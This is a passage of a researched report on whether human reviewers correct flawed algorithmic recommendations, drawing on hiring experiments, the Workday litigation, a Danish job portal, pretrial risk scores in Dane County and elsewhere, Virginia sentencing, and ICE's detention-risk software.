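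Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those people. It also argues that recruiters made the decisions, that each employer chose and configured its own features, and that two companies built the three features in dispute. Workday adds in its filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case did not include it.

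Part of this objection is serious, since people the software never scored have no claim about its scores. But evidence is lacking partly because applicants don't hold the records. They cannot see whether an employer switched a feature on, Workday says the data belongs to employers, and there are hundreds of employers to ask.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed, who may join them and what evidence each side must produce. Lin will hear arguments on the proposed classes and the age collective on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually or give up, and few rejected applicants could afford experts to analyse a hiring model.

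## Hiring: whether recruiters correct flawed recommendations

Workday's argument that recruiters made the decisions would reassure a rejected applicant only if recruiters notice bad advice and act on it. Evidence from experiments and hiring records conflicts on whether they do. In one study, people followed a severely biased tool's recommendations about 90 percent of the time, while in another, hiring professionals chose the applicant their tool recommended only slightly more often than chance. The difference seems to depend partly on whether reviewers have information the software lacks.

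### Three ways to misjudge advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine advice without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it with students on a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students without an automated aid responded to 97 percent of the events they were supposed to catch, compared with 59 percent for students whose aid failed to mention those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two-thirds of students followed it, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. In a 2022 dissertation, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters also checked too little when their software was good, which the dissertation calls "falling asleep at the wheel." Experienced recruiters did better with the lower-quality version.

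People also reject good recommendations. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's or a person's forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Recruiters who have seen a tool make a bad recommendation may likewise ignore its good ones.

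Selective adherence means following machine advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. It can turn fair advice into unfair decisions. Suppose a tool compares a man and a woman for each of 100 jobs and recommends the man for 50 and the woman for 50. A recruiter accepts 45 of the recommendations for men but only 30 of those for women. Men get 65 of the jobs, although the tool favoured neither sex and the recruiter accepted three-quarters of its advice. An employer who looked only at the total number of overrides would think the recruiter was exercising independent judgement.

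*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, is the main study of selective adherence among public officials. In three experiments in the Netherlands, people made decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the experiments found automation bias, defined as deferring more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, and this was equally true of the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

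The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had become public shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it had no comparison group of civil servants unaware of the affair.

### A fair tool and a discriminatory one

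The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals with two kinds of tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. To simulate a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

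In summer 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them advice from a fair model, 477 advice from one of two generic models, and 460 no advice. They told those who got advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well, and most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever model it came from.

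Few participants followed the model's advice. Even when it rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent or so expected on average if they had ignored the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, so the warning had no visible effect.

That weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Without advice, they favoured women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men over women, and Germans over Italians. The paper shows the size of these shifts only in charts. Because the professionals followed the model loosely, their choices were presumably less skewed than its recommendations, but their review did not prevent discrimination.

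Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The label fits loosely, because participants got no feedback and so never saw the model make a mistake. Selective adherence is not clearly present either. They conclude that people followed the generic model more when it shared their preferences, but in their results, personal preferences affected choices equally with a fair model, a generic model or no model. The professionals' biases and the model's seem to have added together without strengthening each other.

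The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, were not willing to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests first when those conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Sterz and colleagues' account of an effective overseer requires fitting intentions, which people who put the company first may lack however much time and authority they have.

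Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, and adding up numbers is unlike most jobs. In the interviews, recruiters said their main advantage over software was judging a candidate's particular situation and less tangible qualities, but the experiment showed them only the six facts that the generic model had already used. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a warning and a right to override are not enough, but weaker evidence about recruiters who can phone an applicant.

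### Choosing between equally qualified applicants

People in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 adults online to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and got usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

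The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control its bias. Each participant did one round without advice, one with neutral advice, one with moderately biased advice and one with severely biased advice. The researchers based the moderate level on the racial bias they measured in three real language models used for ranking CVs, and also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. Severe advice recommended only white or only non-white candidates. The table shows the results for the eight high-status occupations.

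| Advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately anti-white | 26% | 25% |
| Severely anti-white | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. The pattern was much the same for low-status occupations. A low opinion of the advice gave participants only limited protection from its bias. For high-status jobs, those who rated the advice as poor were still 45 percent less likely to favour white candidates when it recommended only non-white ones. Participants who called the advice unimportant largely resisted severe bias that matched a familiar stereotype, such as white men for well-paid jobs, but not severe bias that went against one, perhaps because they recognised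 the stereotypical bias more easily.

Taking an implicit association test before screening the CVs seemed to help. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13 percentage points higher among participants who took the test first than among those who took it afterwards. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13-point difference is only a trend. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, the reminder about stereotypes may matter more than the test itself.

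Two features of the design probably increased the influence of the advice. The participants were not recruited for their hiring experience, and the four good candidates were deliberately hard to tell apart. A participant could therefore use the recommendation to break a tie without ignoring evidence or making a wrong choice. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so a participant doing four rounds would struggle to notice it. Wilson and colleagues also excluded 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15 percent, because participants chose the unsuitable candidate. Less attentive reviewers are therefore underrepresented in the results, although an employer would still face the consequences of their decisions. The researchers later dropped another 429 rounds because of an error in the advice they had shown.

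The professionals in the European experiment saw applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, so they had other reasons for choosing one over another. They also had no four-minute limit and knew how their tool treated gender and nationality. Any of these differences, or their experience, could explain why they followed advice less, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The American result is still a serious warning about near-ties, which are common in real hiring because a ranking's top 20 candidates often look alike on paper.

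The bias in AI hiring recommendations has also changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on applications with white-sounding or Black-sounding names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every tested model released since July 2024 showed either no gap or one that favoured Black applicants, such as 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. This does not undermine Wilson and colleagues' finding that people follow biased recommendations, because their participants followed bias in both directions. But individual recruiters are less likely to correct gaps this small, because they could not detect a difference of two or three percentage points from a few dozen CVs. An employer would have to look for it in the records of thousands of applications.

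### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Records of that kind exist at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. (Mesut Kaya works for Jobindex.)

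They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men whom they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.7 means that recruiters contact seven women for every ten men, if the database contains equal numbers of each. For the software alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the top-ranked candidates.

| Method of choosing candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
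|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

The combination came closest to parity, although the Joint Research Centre's experiment might suggest the opposite. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy was to fill, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 could reflect different kinds of vacancy.

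A comparison within the same vacancies avoids that problem. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the software's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters picked from the list. Recruiters made the software's selection more balanced but did not fully correct the imbalance. The ratio also rose as candidates got more attention. When recruiters worked without recommendations, it was 0.687 for candidates they saw in search results and 0.813 for those they contacted.

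It is less clear how recruiters corrected the recommendations. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, so recruiters could not easily have balanced their lists on purpose. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software learned from a period when recruiters could see names and photographs, and so may repeat older biases that current recruiters have less opportunity to act on. If so, hiding that information may explain part of the correction that the paper attributes to human oversight.

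A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination either, because it compares everyone in the database, not only people qualified for the job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated everyone alike. Comparisons within occupations are more informative, and they vary widely. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64 percent of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management, where men had 75 percent. Jobindex also doesn't know whom employers eventually hired. The study shows what experienced recruiters do in their normal work, which neither experiment could, but it cannot establish that using the software's list made their choices fairer.

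### Two scores for the same applicant

An experiment in a university admissions office is a stronger test of cause and effect among experienced staff. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to predict which applicants a selective American university would admit. The models used the same kinds of data and were about equally accurate, but one learned from one year of past decisions and the other from two. They gave different scores from 1 to 10 to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

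The method avoids the ethical problem of giving real applicants scores that researchers know to be worse, because neither model was clearly better than the other. The models disagreed on 14,305 applicants, and whether an applicant in this group received the higher score was a matter of luck. If admissions officers followed the scores closely, applicants who received the higher score would be admitted more often.

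When the higher score was shown instead of the lower one, the admission rate rose by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger disagreements between the models did not have consistently larger effects. The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point, and so rule out strong dependence on the score. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point would still increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

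The officers had good reasons not to depend on the score. They read recommendation letters that the models did not use, and the university presented the score as a rough guide for directing their attention, not as a recommendation. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers ignored the scores or considered them and discounted small differences. Swapping one score for the other also would not reveal a flaw that both models shared, such as undervaluing applicants from poor schools.

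Child welfare provides more direct evidence that staff can catch a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied hotline workers who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the software when the score they saw was a mistaken estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Like the admissions officers, they could draw on information beyond the score. A recruiter who sees only a ranking and a set of nearly identical CVs has much less information to judge by.

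### AI interviews with human decisions

Software can also give recruiters more information and leave the judgement to them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked its own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills, and in every case a human recruiter assessed the results and decided whether to make an offer.

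About 60 percent of the firm's recruiters had expected AI-led interviews to be lower quality, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Brian Jabarian works. But 9.73 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by a person. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the comparison covered 53,660 applications. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month.

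Recruiters do not seem to have achieved this by hiring worse workers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the workers hired did not decline. They attribute the improvement mainly to more consistent interviews, which drew out more of the information recruiters needed.

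Some of the benefit could come from separating interviewing from assessment rather than from the AI. In the human group, recruiters assessed only interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they assessed interviews they had not taken part in. A firm might get some of the same benefit by having one person interview and another decide, but the experiment had no group that worked this way. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

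The recruiters assessed the AI-led interviews critically. They scored them higher on average than human-led ones, but gave the interview score less weight in their decisions and relied more on the language test. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as a human-led one. An employer who automated the interviews but cut the time for review would not be using the system tested in the experiment.

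The trial does not show whether recruiters correct flawed recommendations, because the AI made none. The applicants, recruiters and jobs were real, and random assignment made the comparison between groups fair. The trial shows that using AI instead of people at one stage can improve results while recruiters still make the decision, at least for entry-level jobs with a structured interview. Hiring a manager or a nurse may depend more on answers that a standard interview guide does not anticipate.

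Applicants mostly accepted the arrangement. They rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, though they found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination were lower with the AI (3.3 percent versus 6.0 percent). However, 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7 percent of the calls.

Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. Those who did had lower test scores on average, so an employer can learn something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment's data. In the model, applicants as a group benefit from having the choice if firms ignore which interviewer they pick. If firms treat the choice as evidence of ability, weaker applicants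 end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random, even when those applicants know how firms will use their choice. An applicant who picks the AI because she is nervous with strangers may lower her chances of being hired.

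## Criminal courts: how judges use and override risk scores

Criminal courts offer another test of whether people correct software's advice, because they record what released defendants go on to do. Researchers have used those records to study how judges respond to risk scores, and one American county ran a randomised trial. The results suggest that judges often override the scores, but few do it well.

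### Three questions about a risk score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it than without it. The answers depend partly on who has which information. The tool uses only recorded facts (X), such as age, charges and past convictions. A judge knows these too, but may also learn relevant facts that are not in the data (U), such as a defendant's remorse. Things that predict little or nothing, such as the judge's own tiredness, can also sway the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these noise (ε).

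The tool's prediction, f(X), uses only the information X that it shares with the judge. The judge's prediction, g(X, U, ε), also depends on information the tool lacks (U) and on random inconsistency, or noise (ε). The tool may predict better because it applies the same rule every time and so avoids this noise, but the judge may predict better because of the additional information.

A hypothetical example shows why the first two answers are not enough to answer the third. Suppose a tool is wrong about 25 defendants in 100, and a judge working alone is wrong about 30. The judge then uses the tool and overrides it in 20 cases. If the tool was wrong in 15 of those, the judge corrects 15 errors and adds 5, so the total falls to 15. If the tool was wrong in only 5 of them, the judge corrects 5 errors and adds 15, so the total rises to 35, which is more than either the tool or the judge makes alone.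 The tool and the number of overrides are the same in both cases.

### What the Public Safety Assessment predicts

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that a released defendant will miss a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags some defendants as being at higher risk of arrest for a violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender, and staff can complete it without interviewing the defendant. In the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) lists the points assigned to each fact. The table applies them to an invented 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence.

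| Fact | Missed hearing | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | No flag |

At 23, the same person would have five points for new crime instead of seven, and a score of 4 instead of 5.

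A separate "decision-making framework" converts the scores into a recommendation about whether to release the defendant. Each jurisdiction writes its own framework to reflect local law, policy and resources, so two counties can make opposite recommendations for a defendant with the same scores.

The PSA is one of the six pretrial tools mentioned earlier, whose area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool that doubled everyone's estimated risk would keep the same AUC, but a judge who took its percentages literally would jail too many people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies check whether, for example, about 10 percent of people with an estimated risk of 10 percent reoffend.

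### Comparing judges with an algorithm

The second question is harder to answer because of what researchers call the selective labels problem. If a judge jails someone the tool would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something the record doesn't show, such as a threat to a witness, which would make them riskier than their records suggest.

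Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by choosing bail cases in which the law let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so a decision to jail someone was mostly a prediction rather than a punishment. The courts had also assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Because cases were assigned at random, the two judges' defendants are alike on average. Researchers can have an algorithm choose the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 70 with the 70 the strict judge released. They know how both groups behaved because everyone in them was released. This method cannot cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and his co-authors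 tried a range of assumptions about them.

In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant missed hearings. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and were too ready to release high-risk people arrested for something minor. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than the judges, presumably because it followed their general approach without their inconsistency.

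These gains assume that a court would always follow the algorithm's recommendations, and they come from a machine-learning model the researchers built, not from a points system like the PSA. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes improved the results, but letting it decide every case did so only under some views of how bad each kind of error is. The evidence that judges predict risk poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence for replacing them with an algorithm.

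### The Dane County trial

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, addressed the third question directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and for even-numbered cases the court received a printout with the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the tool's development, also helped fund the research.

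A judicial officer called a commissioner ran these first hearings, which typically lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. Some defendants could pay, so cash bail did not always mean jail. With or without the printout, the commissioner had information that the tool lacked: a police officer's sworn account of the incident and statements from the lawyers, who sometimes mentioned the defendant's job or family.

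In a paper with the same title as Imai's talk, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
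| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges with the printout followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time. In these counts, however, the commissioner agreed with the recommendations 70 percent of the time without seeing the printout. Seeing it raised agreement by about six percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The printout changed who received cash bail but had almost no effect on how many people did.

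To test whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two errors: giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly, but random assignment should give the two groups about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If the commissioner gave signature bonds to more of those people in one group, he must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on fewer of them.

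With the printout, 53.1 percent of defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 52.4 percent without it. Another 21.3 percent got a signature bond and were arrested again, compared with 22.4 percent without the printout. Both differences favour the printout but are small enough to be chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either error. Even the best rule they found for when to show the printout would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

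#### The tool on its own

If the court had always followed the tool, it would have imposed cash bail in 36 percent of cases instead of about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the resulting errors, since nobody knows how the people on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Even so, following the tool would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed, but it would not clearly have reduced the number of people who got a signature bond and then reoffended.

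Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how one weighs the two errors. For new crimes of any kind, the commissioner alone did better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any weighting tested. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for violent crime and found that the commissioner alone did better even if failing to prevent one violent crime is almost three times as bad as one unnecessary cash bail.

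Much of the tool's harshness may come from the decision-making framework, which local officials could have made more lenient without changing the scores. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against Dane County's recommendations than against the PSA itself. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioner when given the same facts as the PSA. Newer models may use those facts better, but the facts still don't include what a lawyer said in court.

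#### One commissioner

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the trial's hearings, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). This is the trial's biggest limitation, because its 1,891 cases provide a lot of evidence about how he responded to the printout but very little about how other judges would.

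Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the missed-hearing score and the facts behind it, then at pending cases, then at the new-crime score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too crude, and largely ignored the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. But he called the printout as a whole "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or time in jail.

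He also thought he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he was right, the tool may have influenced his decisions in both groups, and the comparison understates its effect.

#### The final results

By January 2024 the researchers had results for the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the printout changed decisions somewhat. For example, among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 45 percent got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58 percent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The printout had no significant effect on missed hearings, new crimes, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28 percent of defendants were arrested again when the printout was available,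 compared with 27 percent when it was not.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed hearings only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have changed the behaviour of only those defendants, however the commissioner used them.

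### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Predictions matter less in sentencing than in bail, because a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores, but that the state saw no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reports that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If automation bias grew with familiarity, one would expect judges to use them more.

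Judges were often more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended. Young people reoffend more, so the tool rates them as riskier, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison despite a high score may agree with the prediction but think prison would be unjust, in which case the decision should not be counted as a mistake about risk.

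Some departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race also predicted when judges deviated, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences, and suggest that bias may be the reason. The discretion that let judges be lenient with young defendants may also have let them treat Black defendants more harshly.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This result is tentative because it assumes that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had used something in U to imprison the more dangerous people at a given score, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation showed.

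### Which judges override well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In the earlier invented example, 20 random overrides of a tool that is right 75 percent of the time would on average correct 5 errors and add 15, producing the bad outcome of 35 errors in total.

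The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues collected case-file facts that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had extra information, but the better judges seem to have picked out the useful part, while the weaker ones reacted to noise.

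Ten percent of 62 is only about six judges, so this account of what they do well is suggestive at best. The finding that most judges override badly is better supported, because it fits what Kleinberg and Rambachan found with different data.

In Dane County, by contrast, a commissioner did better than the tool. This may be because Hanson is one of the few who judge risk well, or because the tool's recommendations were so harsh that they were unusually easy to improve on. Of the 232 recommendations he rejected after seeing the printout, 162 were for cash bail. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, since it has almost no other judges to compare him with.

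### Why judges override more than some laboratory participants

Bail judges reject recommendations far more often than participants in the American hiring experiment did, partly because judges have more information. The participants were choosing between equally good CVs and had little besides the advice to tell them apart. A judge hears from two lawyers and reads a police officer's account, and so has more reasons, good and bad, to disagree with the tool.

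Not all laboratory studies show deference. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them an algorithm's advice. Participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. As in Dane County, people can agree with a tool much of the time without being influenced by it, because they reached the same conclusion on their own. Studies that report only how often people agree with a tool can therefore overstate their deference.

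In an experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone. Seeing the score lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but participants were more inclined to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones in response to it. A court that checked only the tool for bias would miss this difference, because it arose from how people used the score.

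The participants were not judges, and no defendant's liberty depended on their answers. This matters because judges have more to fear from a mistaken release than from a mistaken detention, and a recommendation can change how they weigh the two. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

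Elections can push judges the other way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual release decisions afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have protected judges from criticism more than it protected the public.

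## Immigration: how agencies steer officers through software

Unlike elected judges, immigration officers answer to supervisors, and their agency also controls the software they use. The agency can therefore change thousands of decisions without taking away any officer's formal power to decide. It can remove an option from the screen, make one answer quicker to give than another, or choose which cases officers see first. In June 2017 an American agency changed the options in its detention tool, and releases fell by about half.

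### The Risk Classification Assessment

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), introduced the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in 2012 and extended it nationwide in January 2013. Reformers hoped the assessment would reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to disappear.

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how the software worked. ICE had 48 hours after taking someone into custody to make a first decision. An officer interviewed the migrant, and the software combined the answers with records such as the FBI's criminal history database. The software checked for any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious mental illness, and any legal ground for mandatory detention. It also rated the person's danger to the public and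 risk of flight as low, medium or high. The flight rating originally took account of family ties, a stable address, a lawyer, permission to work and length of residence.

The two ratings together produced one of four recommendations: release, detention with the chance to pay a bond and leave, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The officer either agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision. Where detention was not mandatory, the law allowed ICE to release people and required it to consider each case individually.

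Over seven years, ICE changed the results without altering anyone's duties. It adjusted the points for each factor, the severity assigned to each crime, the thresholds between low, medium and high, and the recommendation attached to each pair of ratings.

| Version in use | Main features |
|---|---|
| October 2012 to December 2013 | Points based on the Obama administration's enforcement priorities; all four recommendations available |
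| December 2013 to January 2015 | Scoring closer to the decisions supervisors were already making |
| From February 2015 | New enforcement priorities; no bond recommendations |
| From June 2017 | No release recommendations; far fewer referrals to supervisors |

Staff also influenced the software. Supervisors often overruled the tool, so ICE changed it in the second version. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the first published account of the algorithm, found that ICE moved some people from low to moderate danger and left more decisions to supervisors from the start. Koulish (2019) examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and also concluded that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool. The drop in overrides therefore isn't evidence that staff had come to trust a better measure of risk, since ICE had moved the recommendations closer to what staff already did.

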